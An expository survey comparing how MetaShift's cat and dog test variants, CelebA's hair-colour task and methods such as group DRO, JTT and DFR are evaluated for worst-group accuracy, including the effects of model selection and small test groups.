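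A subset's name is useful only if the tag identifies the difference that matters to the classifier. Some tags are wrong, which is why *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations, left MetaShift out. Correct tags can also mislead. Dogs photographed with surfboards may be wetter, farther from the camera and of different breeds than dogs photographed with shelves, and a classifier may fail on the surfboard photographs because of those differences rather than the surfboards.

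*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) varies the kind of object instead of its surroundings. It combines ImageNet classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and randomly divides the original classes between training and test. A classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. Santurkar and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, although it is domain generalisation in Koh and colleagues' sense. BREEDS and MetaShift overlap where MetaShift uses object attributes, because a change from cat(orange) to cat(white) alters the animal itself.

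BREEDS controls the size of the shift mainly through the breadth of its classes, since dividing a narrow class such as "bear" between training and test produces a smaller shift than dividing "mammal". ImageNet's hierarchy was unsuitable because it groups things by word meaning, which makes umbrellas and roofs both "coverings", so Santurkar and colleagues rearranged it by hand according to what things look like. They also showed people only training images, without class names, and asked them to sort the test images. People's accuracy fell only slightly, whereas ordinary classifiers lost more than 30 points in most cases. This is good evidence that the test images are still recognisable as members of the same classes. Liang and Zou report no such check with people for MetaShift.

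MetaShift calculates the distance $d$ from tags alone, so it also relies on the assumption that contexts which often occur together look alike. An indirect test comes from Liang and Zou, who trained classifiers to tell trucks from buses, horses from elephants and cups from bowls. In each task, they varied the first class's training contexts and kept its test context fixed. The table gives the accuracy of ERM, with the distance between training and test contexts in brackets.

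| Test images | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks with airplanes | 95.0% (0.81) | 86.3% (1.20) | 70.2% (1.42) | 60.9% (1.52) |
| Horses with barns | 96.4% (0.44) | 82.1% (0.63) | 79.3% (0.89) | 72.9% (1.44) |
| Cups with coffee | 88.8% (0.16) | 76.8% (0.47) | 40.1% (1.03) | 27.6% (1.31) |

Accuracy falls at every step in all three rows, as it would if $d$ measured a real difference between the images. But each class has its own graph, so $d$ can at best rank the shifts within one class. Trucks at a distance of 1.42, for example, were far easier than cups at 1.03. With only four training sets per class, the steady decline could also partly reflect the contexts that Liang and Zou chose.

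*NICO++* (2022), an enlarged successor to NICO, measures shift from the images instead, by training models on them. By this measure, changing the background can produce as large a shift as changing the style, for example from photographs to drawings. The method can detect differences that no annotator tagged, but it does not show what they are, and the result depends on the models used.

*Stranger Things* (2026) also uses the co-occurrence of objects, but to sort scenes by how unusual they are. Its typical scenes show a fire hydrant near cars and parking meters, and its strangest ones show it near a giraffe or a toaster. MetaShift's distance compares two contexts of the same class rather than measuring how unusual a scene is. Both contexts may be ordinary, such as a dog on a boat and a dog beside a shelf.

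## The cat and dog tests drawn from MetaShift

MetaShift's users choose their own training and test sets, so a column headed "MetaShift" in a results table can refer to any of several tests. In nearly all of them, a classifier must tell cats from dogs. In some, the test animals appear in a context that did not occur in training, while in others, training and test contain the same indoor and outdoor scenes in different proportions. In Liang and Zou's own experiments on cats and dogs, ERM scored anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on the training and test sets.

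### Dogs with shelves

Liang and Zou tested domain generalisation on 129 images of dogs with shelves. The cats in the training set always came from the sofa and bed subsets. The dogs came from one of four pairs of contexts at increasing distances $d$ from the shelf subset in the meta-graph: cabinets and beds (0.44), bags and boxes (0.71), benches and bikes (1.12), or boats and surfboards (1.43). Each training set had 400 images.

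The MetaShift paper compared ERM with group DRO and three methods designed to make a network's internal features work equally well in every training domain. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features, and CDANN reduces such differences through adversarial training.

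| Method | Cabinets and beds (0.44) | Benches and bikes (1.12) | Boats and surfboards (1.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| IRM | 81.4% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.7% | 43.4% | 26.4% |
| CORAL | 79.8% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
| CDANN | 72.9% | 38.0% | 32.6% |

With bags and boxes, ERM scored 60.5% and the other methods between 58% and 63%. ERM was the best method at the shortest distance and the worst at the two longest, where CORAL and IRM each scored highest once. All but one of the scores in the table correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 129 images, so they probably come from single runs rather than averages. At the longest distance, IRM classified 13 more dogs correctly than ERM.

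A more basic weakness is that the test contains no cats. A program that answered "dog" to every picture would score 100%. Accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier calls "dog", so a higher score doesn't show whether a method recognises dogs better or just answers "dog" more often. Liang and Zou's tests with trucks, horses and cups have the same design. A version with ten kinds of animal, in which ERM's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 26.5% over the same four distances, does too, because its test set still contains only dogs with shelves. MetaShift's download instructions also list a folder of cats with shelves, so a test with both animals would have been possible.

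The missing cats also make the drop hard to explain. As the training dogs' surroundings become less like the shelves in the test images, they also become easier to distinguish from the training cats' surroundings. In the nearest training set, both animals appear with beds. In the farthest, all the dogs appear with boats or surfboards and all the cats with sofas or beds, so a network can fit the training images by associating furniture with cats. Such a network would label a dog beside a shelf as a cat, as ERM did for three quarters of the test images. The fall in accuracy from 84% to 24% may therefore reflect both an unfamiliar context and a stronger spurious correlation.

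This also helps to explain why $d$ is not comparable across classes. ERM recognised only 24.0% of the dogs at a distance of 1.43, but 70.2% of the trucks at 1.42. The distance is measured between a class's training contexts and its own test context, without regard to the other class. The network had to distinguish trucks from buses pictured with clocks and traffic lights. Those pictures are mostly street scenes, as are many pictures of trucks, so the network had less opportunity to use the surroundings as a substitute for the vehicle.

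### Cats indoors and dogs outdoors

For subpopulation shift, Liang and Zou used the general tags "indoor" and "outdoor". The training set has 1,700 images. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs, the two minority groups, together make up 12%, 6% or 1% (about 17 images) of it, depending on the version. The test set has 576 images, 144 from each group. A program that always answered "dog" would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% because it would get every cat wrong.

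| Worst-group accuracy | 12% minority | 6% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| IRM | 72.9% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| Group DRO | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| CORAL | 66.7% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| CDANN | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

ERM's average accuracy was 84.0%, 82.3% and 75.9%. Liang and Zou write that the other methods typically beat ERM on the worst group, but the table supports this only weakly. The other methods score higher than ERM in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and several of the differences amount to two or three test images. No method is best in every column.

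Liang and Zou ran two more versions of this test. One adds eight other animals to the training set but measures accuracy only on cats and dogs. The other uses photographs from COCO, with 3,000 training images, minority shares of 13%, 7% and 1%, and a balanced test set of 524 images. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 64.6% to 33.9% in the ten-animal version and from 72.2% to 45.2% on COCO. Across all three versions, the specialised methods beat ERM in 11 of 12 comparisons when the minority share was 1%, but in only 3 of 12 when it was 6% or 7%.

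The baseline in these comparisons, however, is not quite ordinary ERM, which minimises the average loss over the training images. Liang and Zou ran every method with DomainBed, a code library for comparing domain generalisation methods, and they acknowledge that its version of ERM upsamples minority domains, meaning that it shows the network images from small domains more often than their share of the data. If the code draws equally from the majority and minority groups, an image from a minority group would come up about 7 times as often as one from a majority group when the minority share is 12%, and 99 times as often when it is 1%. The baseline therefore already includes part of the remedy that the other methods are supposed to provide, so the gap between those methods and ordinary ERM could be larger than the table shows. For the same reason, the scores are a poor reference point for papers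 that use ordinary ERM.

Liang and Zou also used the subsets to study how training on one context affects accuracy in another. They trained a network on 50 images from each of 26 cat and dog subsets and, after every training step, measured the change in loss on those subsets and on 22 others. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each training subset had contributed to each change. Training on indoor cats tended to raise the loss on indoor dogs, and vice versa, as one would expect if the network was using the setting. Yet dogs with other animals, who were mostly outdoors, benefited more from training on indoor dogs than on dogs with trucks. Liang and Zou suggest that conflicting examples may force a network to learn features that generalise. Cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees had little effect on the other subsets, apparently because they were too easy. When Liang and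 Zou left both out of training, the network still classified 98.1% of the cats with faucets and 96.6% of the dogs with frisbees correctly.

### The "unmixed" version and SubpopBench

SubpopBench's version of the indoor/outdoor task differs from Liang and Zou's. Yang and colleagues write that they used the "unmixed" version generated by Liang and Zou's code. According to MetaShift's instructions, the script produces both a mixed and an unmixed version. The mixed version has all four groups in training and reproduces the published experiments. The unmixed version, included "for other potential uses", keeps each group in its own folder. Its training folder contains only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and its test folder contains only outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

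SubpopBench cannot have kept that layout, because even the smallest group in its training set has 196 images. The benchmark has 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images, almost exactly 65%, 10% and 25% of the total. Yang and colleagues, or the code they used, probably pooled the images from the four folders and split them again.

They give the size of the largest group (789 images, or 34.7%) and the smallest (196, or 8.6%). The other two can be estimated from their measures of imbalance:

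1. The largest and smallest groups have 985 images together, which leaves 1,291 for the other two.
2. The difference between these totals is 13% of the training set. This equals the reported gap between the two classes, so the largest and smallest groups must show the same animal.
3. The reported gap between indoor and outdoor images is 14%, which puts the remaining groups at about 780 and 510.

These counts also reproduce the reported Cramér's V of 0.41. They do not reveal which animal the smallest group shows, but outdoor cats are the likelier candidate, because photographs of dogs indoors are common. On that assumption, the training set looks like this:

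| | Indoor | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 789 | 196 |
| Dogs | about 510 | about 780 |

About 31% of the training images in SubpopBench's version go against the correlation, compared with at most 12% in Liang and Zou's, so SubpopBench's task is considerably milder. Predicting "cat" indoors and "dog" outdoors would be right for about 69% of the training images, while always answering "dog" would be right for 57%. Unlike gender in CelebA, the setting alone helps predict the label, but a network that relied only on the setting would still make many training errors.

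*LADDER* (2024), which uses language models to find and correct a classifier's systematic errors, also reports using the "unmixed" version from the authors' code. Readers cannot tell from the word "unmixed" alone whether the training set contained any outdoor cats.

In *$A^2$*, by contrast, the groups follow the folder layout. All the training cats are indoors and all the training dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses this, so a classifier that used only the setting would get every test image wrong. The smallest version of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, reached 59.8% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worse of the two groups. A version about 14 times as large reached 80.0% and 79.2%. For each model, the average and worst-group accuracies are close because both test groups reverse the training correlation.

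This version also removes the examples that many robustness methods depend on. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on data with balanced groups, scored 54.5% on the worse group with the small model, slightly below the same model's score without DFR. That is unsurprising if the training data contain no outdoor cats or indoor dogs to balance.

### Shelf tests with both animals

Other papers also test on images with shelves, but include cats as well as dogs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include Liang and Zou, tests on 306 images of dogs with shelves and 235 of cats with shelves, and reports the lower of the two accuracies. It proposes LISA, which blends pairs of training images. In this task, each pair shows the same animal in different contexts, which makes the context a less reliable clue to the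 animal.

The cat training images again come from the sofa and bed subsets, and the dog training sets are at the same four distances as before. The paper's appendix lists only three dog training sets and has "beach" where MetaShift's list has "bench", so MetaShift is the better source of contexts for repeating the experiment.

| Distance of the training dogs | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, LISA |
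|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.71 | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| 1.12 | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| 1.43 | 33.2% | 37.5% |

The decline for ERM is less steep than in the test with dogs only, but it confirms that the original drop was not due only to the one-class design. The paper reports that LISA beats the best competing method by 9.6% at the longest distance, which is a relative gain and equals 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

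*Discover and Cure* (2023) turned one of these four settings into a fixed dataset. Its 1,123 training images show 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. The shelf images are split into a validation set of 34 cats and 47 dogs and a test set of 201 cats and 259 dogs. Together these match the 235 cats and 306 dogs in Yao and colleagues' test, so the later paper evidently set aside about 15% of the earlier test images for validation. Researchers who use this version can therefore choose their model using shelf images, the same context as in the test, although the training set has none.

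Worst-group accuracy means something different here than in CelebA. Each training context contains only cats or only dogs, so no minority group breaks the correlation. Group DRO can give more weight to dogs with benches, for example, but not to dogs on sofas, because the training set has none. The worst group at test time is whichever animal the classifier recognises less often beside a shelf.

*Discover and Cure* proposes DISC, a method that looks for concepts, such as "bed", that the network links to one class, and blends synthetic pictures of them into training images of the other class. Its main results on this task are:

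| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.9% | 62.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.6% | 66.0% |
| LISA | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| DISC | 75.5% | 73.5% |

DISC's accuracy is 11.4 points higher than ERM's on the worst group but only 2.6 points higher on average. The two groups are similar in size, so accuracy on the other animal must have fallen. Much of the worst-group gain therefore came from dividing the errors more evenly between cats and dogs.

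The table also conflicts with LISA's original results. With the dogs at a distance of 1.12, the setting that *Discover and Cure* adopted, Yao and colleagues reported 52.1% for ERM and 54.2% for LISA. In *Discover and Cure*, ERM scored ten points higher than it had in the original results, and LISA did worse than ERM. The test images are largely the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how the networks were trained and selected, or from chance, since ERM's score in the later paper varied by 4.8 points between runs. It is therefore not safe to combine figures from different papers, even when they use the same contexts.

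### Versions in recent papers

*Discover and Cure*'s split remains in use. *HSFM* (2026), which retrains classifiers using their hardest examples, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) both report its counts for every group. *$A^2$* (2026) uses the reversed indoor/outdoor test instead. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a separate worst-group accuracy for each of four MetaShift subsets. *SwordBench* considered only cats and dogs when it rejected MetaShift, and the wrong labels it cites come from the shelf, sofa, bed and bike subsets, all of which *Discover and Cure* uses.

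Recent papers use different versions of the test, and a score is hard to interpret without the group counts. The table lists the main cat and dog tests.

| Version | Training set | Test set | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, new context | 400 images; cats with sofas or beds, dogs in one of four pairs of contexts | 129 dogs with shelves | Accuracy on dogs |
| Yao and colleagues | Cats with sofas or beds, dogs at the same four distances | 306 dogs and 235 cats with shelves | Worse of two groups |
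| *Discover and Cure* | 1,123 images; cats with sofas or beds, dogs with benches or bikes | 259 dogs and 201 cats with shelves | Worse of two groups |
| Liang and Zou, changed proportions | 1,700 images; 12%, 6% or 1% against the correlation | 576 images, balanced | Worst of four groups |
| Liang and Zou, COCO | 3,000 images; 13%, 7% or 1% against the correlation | 524 images, balanced | Worst of four groups |
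| Yang and colleagues, SubpopBench | 2,276 images; about 31% against the correlation | 874 images | Worst of four groups |
| *$A^2$* | Indoor cats and outdoor dogs only | Outdoor cats and indoor dogs only | Average, and worse of two groups |

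## How training and model selection change the scores

Scores on CelebA's hair-colour task also vary widely between papers, even though the task, unlike the cat and dog tests, has one official split and one set of groups. For ERM alone, three papers report worst-group accuracies from 25.0% to 79.7%. All three used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on a large collection of other photographs. The papers differ in how long they trained it, how strongly they kept it from memorising the training images, how many settings they tried, and which score they used to pick the final network. These choices can change the result as much as the training method does.

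### How group DRO updates the network

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this goal with a weight $q_g$ for each group, where the weights are never negative and sum to 1:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \hat R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\hat R_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$. The algorithm adjusts the weights and the network in turn:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
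2. Raise the group's weight according to the loss on that example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights change, and $\eta_\theta$ sets how fast the network changes. In practice, the algorithm processes images in batches and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

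Suppose the loss is 1.2 on blond men and 0.2 on each of the other three groups, all weights start at 25%, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. If these losses stayed fixed, the weight of blond men would reach 48% after ten updates per group and 87% after thirty. In real training, the loss on blond men falls as their weight rises, and the weights stop changing once all four losses are equal. ERM weights every image equally, so blond men receive 0.85% of the total weight.

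An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the single group with the highest loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so their version changes the group weights gradually. They proved that this version converges when the loss is convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

On CelebA, group DRO at first did not improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and both methods scored 41.1%. They then repeated the experiment with two forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. One was a much stronger penalty on large weights, and the other was stopping after a single epoch.

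| Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

After 50 epochs, both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, with a loss close to zero. Group DRO's reweighting then has almost no effect, because with so little loss the gradient in step 4 is close to zero whatever the value of $q_g$. A network that fits every training image perfectly is optimal for both methods. Accuracy on blond men drops from nearly 100% on the training images to 41.1% on new faces.

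A simulation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can fit minority examples without learning the right feature. The artificial data have one feature that defines the label, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The model trained with ERM used the spurious feature for the majority groups and memorised the noise in the minority examples. That noise does not recur in new data, so the model failed on new minority examples.

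Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient $\lambda$ of the weight penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which is added to the loss, from 0.0001 to 0.1. The network could then no longer fit every training image, and the remaining errors depended on the training method. With ERM, accuracy on the worst training group fell to 40.4%, because that group barely affects the average. With group DRO, it stayed at 93.4%. The test scores showed a similar gap.

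Regularisation does not improve worst-group accuracy by itself. With the strong penalty, ERM had the highest average accuracy in the table, but its worst-group accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

This explanation is incomplete. On Waterbirds, both methods also fitted the training set perfectly, but group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group and ERM scored 60.0%. Two networks with almost no training loss can still differ, so the weights used earlier in training can affect the result.

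Even with regularisation, small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tried to compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. On CelebA, this term is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%.

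### Balancing the groups directly

Researchers can also give the groups fixed weights. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, called upweighting, the network trains on images from all four groups equally often, so each image of a blond man appears about 52 times as often as each image of a non-blond woman. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for upweighting and 88.9% for group DRO, so fixed weights provided most of the improvement over ERM.

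Weighting groups equally is not always best, because some groups are harder to learn than others. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, upweighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, group DRO's solution also minimises the loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. For neural networks, such a weighting may not exist, and finding it would be as hard as solving the original problem.

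The simplest remedy is to discard images until every group is the size of the smallest. On CelebA, this leaves 1,387 images per group, or 5,548 in total, which is 3.4% of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% this way, compared with 86.9% in the same experiments for group DRO, which uses the full training set.

### Training without group annotations

Group DRO and group balancing require the attribute for every training image. CelebA already has gender annotations, but in other applications attribute annotations can be very expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes JTT, a method for training sets without these annotations. JTT first trains a network with ERM and regularisation and records the training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second network with more weight on those images.

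JTT works if the first network's errors are concentrated in the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues' results give an idea of how far this holds on CelebA. After one epoch of ERM, their network classified 91.3% of all training images correctly but only 14.2% of those in the worst group. If the worst group was blond men, they made up about 8% of the errors, which is ten times their share of the training set, but JTT would still mostly emphasise images of other people.

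In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, JTT scored 75.6% on CelebA's worst group, below ERM's 79.7%. JTT's score had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the whole network with ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a validation set with balanced groups. The earlier layers turn an image into features, and the last layer combines these features into a prediction. If the network has learned separate features for hair and gender, the new last layer can rely more on hair.

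Yang and colleagues tested the idea behind DFR by balancing the data for one part of the network at a time. On datasets where spurious correlation was the main problem, balancing the data for the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1% relative to ERM, while balancing it for the earlier layers lowered accuracy by 0.3%. Apparently, ERM had already learned useful features, but its last layer combined them badly.

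Most methods use the validation set only to choose a network, but DFR also trains on it, an advantage that is easy to overlook in a results table. CelebA's validation set contains about 180 blond men, so balancing its four groups would leave about 730 images.

### One method, seven scores

ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends heavily on the protocol, although the training objective is the same each time. The table lists this accuracy under seven protocols.

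| Source | Training and selection | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 25.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 50 epochs, usual penalty | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Three penalties; best epoch by worst-group validation accuracy | 47.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 random settings; selection by worst-class validation accuracy | 57.6% |
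| Yang and colleagues | 16 random settings; selection by worst-group test accuracy | 62.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 random settings; best epoch by worst-group validation accuracy | 79.7% |

Idrissi and colleagues ran the widest search, varying the learning rate, the weight penalty and the batch size (from 2 to 128 images). They trained networks with 50 combinations of these settings for 60 epochs each, which produced 3,000 candidates, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Yang and colleagues varied only the learning rate and the batch size (from 64 to 128 images) for ResNet-50.

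Networks with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in their accuracy on blond men, so a search over many networks has a good chance of finding one that does well on them. Idrissi and colleagues trained their ERM networks without gender annotations but used those of 19,867 validation images to choose among them, so it would be misleading to call this a method without group information.

The wide search also reduces the apparent benefit of group DRO. Group DRO led ERM by 41 points in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison but by only 7 points in Idrissi and colleagues'. Group DRO scored about the same in both papers (88.9% and 86.9%), so nearly all of the change comes from ERM's higher score in the second.

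### Which attributes the researchers know

SubpopBench tests each method in three settings. The researchers know the attributes for none of the data, for the validation set only, or for both the training and validation sets. In the second setting, they can use the attributes to select a network but not to train it. When the training attributes are missing, a method designed for groups uses the classes instead. On CelebA, for example, Group DRO then minimises the loss of whichever class is worse, blond or non-blond.

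The table gives worst-group accuracies. "Resampling" shows the network equal numbers of images from each class, or from each group if the training attributes are known. "Weighted last layer" retrains the last layer with more weight on the smaller class or group. It was the best method on MetaShift when no attributes were known.

| Method | CelebA, none | CelebA, validation | CelebA, both | MetaShift, none | MetaShift, validation | MetaShift, both |
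|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 57.6% | 62.6% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Group DRO | 68.3% | 78.5% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Resampling | 74.1% | 82.2% | 87.4% | 81.0% | 80.5% | 85.6% |
| JTT | 48.3% | 66.0% | 70.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| DFR | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 81.4% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Weighted last layer | 70.7% | 71.1% | 87.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.6% |

Yang and colleagues selected networks for the "both" columns by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best possible performance. A real user could not do this, so these columns need a correction. ERM does not use training attributes, so its gain of 5.0 points on CelebA must come from the change in selection. Some of the other methods' gains in these columns will have the same cause.

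On CelebA, attributes add 10 points for group DRO, 13 for DFR and 18 for JTT, even when they are available only for validation. Idrissi and colleagues likewise conclude that group information matters more for selecting a model than for training it.

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about doing without validation attributes. They report that the loss averages less than 2% across all 12 datasets if researchers select models by worst-class accuracy. On CelebA, however, the mean loss over the 17 methods tested in both settings is 5.7 points, while on MetaShift there is none.

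MetaShift's scores also vary much less between methods. Without attributes, 16 of the 17 methods score between 79.0% and 85.1%. Even with all attributes available and models selected on the test set, the best method reaches only 85.9%, 3.3 points above ERM. Whether gaps of this size are larger than chance would produce depends on the number of test images in the worst group.

### Choosing when to stop training

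A network's worst-group accuracy can rise and fall during training, so the result also depends on when training stops. Yang and colleagues compared rules that choose the stopping point without attribute labels. For many networks, they measured how much lower the worst-group test accuracy was under each rule than at the best possible stopping point.

| Stop at the validation set's | Loss on CelebA | Loss on MetaShift |
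|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Lowest calibration error | 20.5 points | 20.9 points |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. Calibration error measures the gap between the network's confidence and how often it is right.

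Average accuracy on CelebA is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because blond men are so rare. Classifying all of them correctly instead of none would raise the average by only 0.9 points. MetaShift's smallest group is a much larger share of the data, so average accuracy on MetaShift is a better guide to the worst group.

Worst-class accuracy does not use gender either, but it gives the blond class much more influence. A network that predicts "blond" only on strong evidence will miss many blond women as well as most blond men. Selecting for higher accuracy on the blond class therefore tends to favour networks that predict "blond" on weaker evidence for everyone, which also raises accuracy on blond men.

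MetaShift is not safe from every bad rule, as the last row shows. Choosing the best-calibrated network costs as much there as on CelebA.

Idrissi and colleagues measured a similar effect when they selected both the settings and the epoch by average accuracy. Across their four datasets, scores fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO.

### How much of CelebA's gap class balancing closes

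Class balancing corrects only one of CelebA's two imbalances and leaves the correlation between hair colour and gender in place. In a class-balanced training set, a man's prior odds of being blond rise from 1:48 to about 1:8. The small model of hair evidence used earlier for the hair-colour task predicts that this change raises accuracy on blond men from 47% to 71%, closing about 55% of the gap to the 91% accuracy of a classifier that uses the hair alone.

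The improvement from class resampling depends on whether attributes are available for model selection. In SubpopBench, class resampling without attributes raises worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%. The best score with all attributes is DFR's 90.4%, so resampling closes half of the gap. Yang and colleagues selected the DFR network on the test set, so the true gap is probably smaller and the share closed by resampling somewhat larger. If researchers can use validation attributes to select the network, class resampling reaches 82.2%, which closes three quarters of the gap.

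The gap between ERM and group DRO is much smaller in Idrissi and colleagues' results, where ERM scored 79.7% and group DRO scored 86.9%. Class reweighting, which draws equally from the two classes, scored 82.9%, closing 44% of the gap. Discarding non-blond images until the classes were equal scored only 79.9%, almost no improvement over ERM. These scores varied by one to four points between runs, so the percentages are rough.

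About half is a reasonable estimate for CelebA. Class-balanced ERM is therefore a more informative baseline than plain ERM, because only a gain over class-balanced ERM suggests that a method has dealt with the gender correlation. MetaShift's classes are almost equal in size, so class resampling has little to correct there, and it scored slightly below ERM.

AUROC scores also support the view that much of the improvement on CelebA comes from a lower threshold for answering "blond". AUROC is the probability that a network gives a random blond person a higher blond score than a random non-blond person, so it does not depend on the threshold. With all attributes known, it was 98.4% for ERM, 98.1% for group DRO and 97.9% for DFR, so the methods rank people by hair colour about equally well overall. This evidence is limited because there are too few blond men to affect AUROC much.

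A lower threshold also produces more false positives. Of the people ERM classified as blond, annotators had labeled 76.4% blond, compared with 61.5% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. On the 19,962 test images, group DRO classified roughly 50 more blond men correctly than ERM but made about 740 more errors in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common blond men will be where the classifier is used and how much an error on each group matters.

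### Different starting networks

These CelebA and SubpopBench scores were published between 2019 and 2023 and all come from ResNet-50, so they are more useful as historical baselines than as a measure of what current networks can do. The starting network can change the worst-group accuracy even when the training method stays the same. Yang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. ERM scored 51.2% on the worst group when the network had first been trained on the 1.2 million images of the standard ImageNet set, and 82.7% when it had first been trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

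They did not repeat this test on CelebA or MetaShift, but the gain from a larger DINOv2 in *$A^2$*'s reversed indoor/outdoor test is consistent with their result. A new method's score on either dataset is therefore comparable with the figures above only if the paper also reports ERM with the same starting network, search and selection rule.

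## How precisely the test groups measure accuracy

Two methods that share a starting network, hyperparameter search and selection rule can still get different scores by chance, because each group's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of test images. Worst-group accuracy is often the accuracy on the smallest group, so it is one of the least precise numbers in a results table. The smallest group has 180 of the 19,962 test images in CelebA, and probably 65 of the 874 in SubpopBench's version of MetaShift.

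### Standard errors of the smallest groups

Let $p$ be a classifier's true accuracy on a group, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of such images. On $n$ independent test images from the group, the measured accuracy typically misses $p$ by about one standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this formula to the main tests, assuming a true accuracy of 80%.

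| Test | Group | Images | Value of one image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 180 | 0.56 points | 3.0 points |
| Liang and Zou, new context | Dogs with shelves | 129 | 0.78 points | 3.5 points |
| Liang and Zou, changed proportions | Each of the four groups | 144 | 0.69 points | 3.3 points |
| *Discover and Cure* | Cats with shelves | 201 | 0.50 points | 2.8 points |
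| SubpopBench, MetaShift | Smallest group | probably 65 | 1.54 points | 5.0 points |

CelebA's other test groups are far larger, with 2,480 blond women, 7,535 non-blond men and 9,767 non-blond women. Their standard errors at the same accuracy are all below one percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty in CelebA's worst-group accuracy comes from the blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues report this standard error with their tuned scores: 88.9% ± 2.3 points for group DRO, 83.3% ± 2.8 for upweighting and 47.8% ± 3.7 for ERM. All three errors match a group of 180 images. The 95% confidence interval for group DRO runs from about 84% to 93%. Its 41-point lead over ERM is far too large to be chance. Its lead over upweighting is 5.6 points, or ten images, which is about one and a half standard errors of the difference if the two scores are treated as coming from separate test sets.

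Halving the standard error requires four times as many images. For CelebA, that would mean 720 blond men in the test set, about two fifths of all the blond men in the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues changed the split for another of their datasets, MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The standard split puts about 90% of the examples in training. They pooled the public data and split it again, with 30% of the examples in the test set, which gave a better estimate for rare groups.

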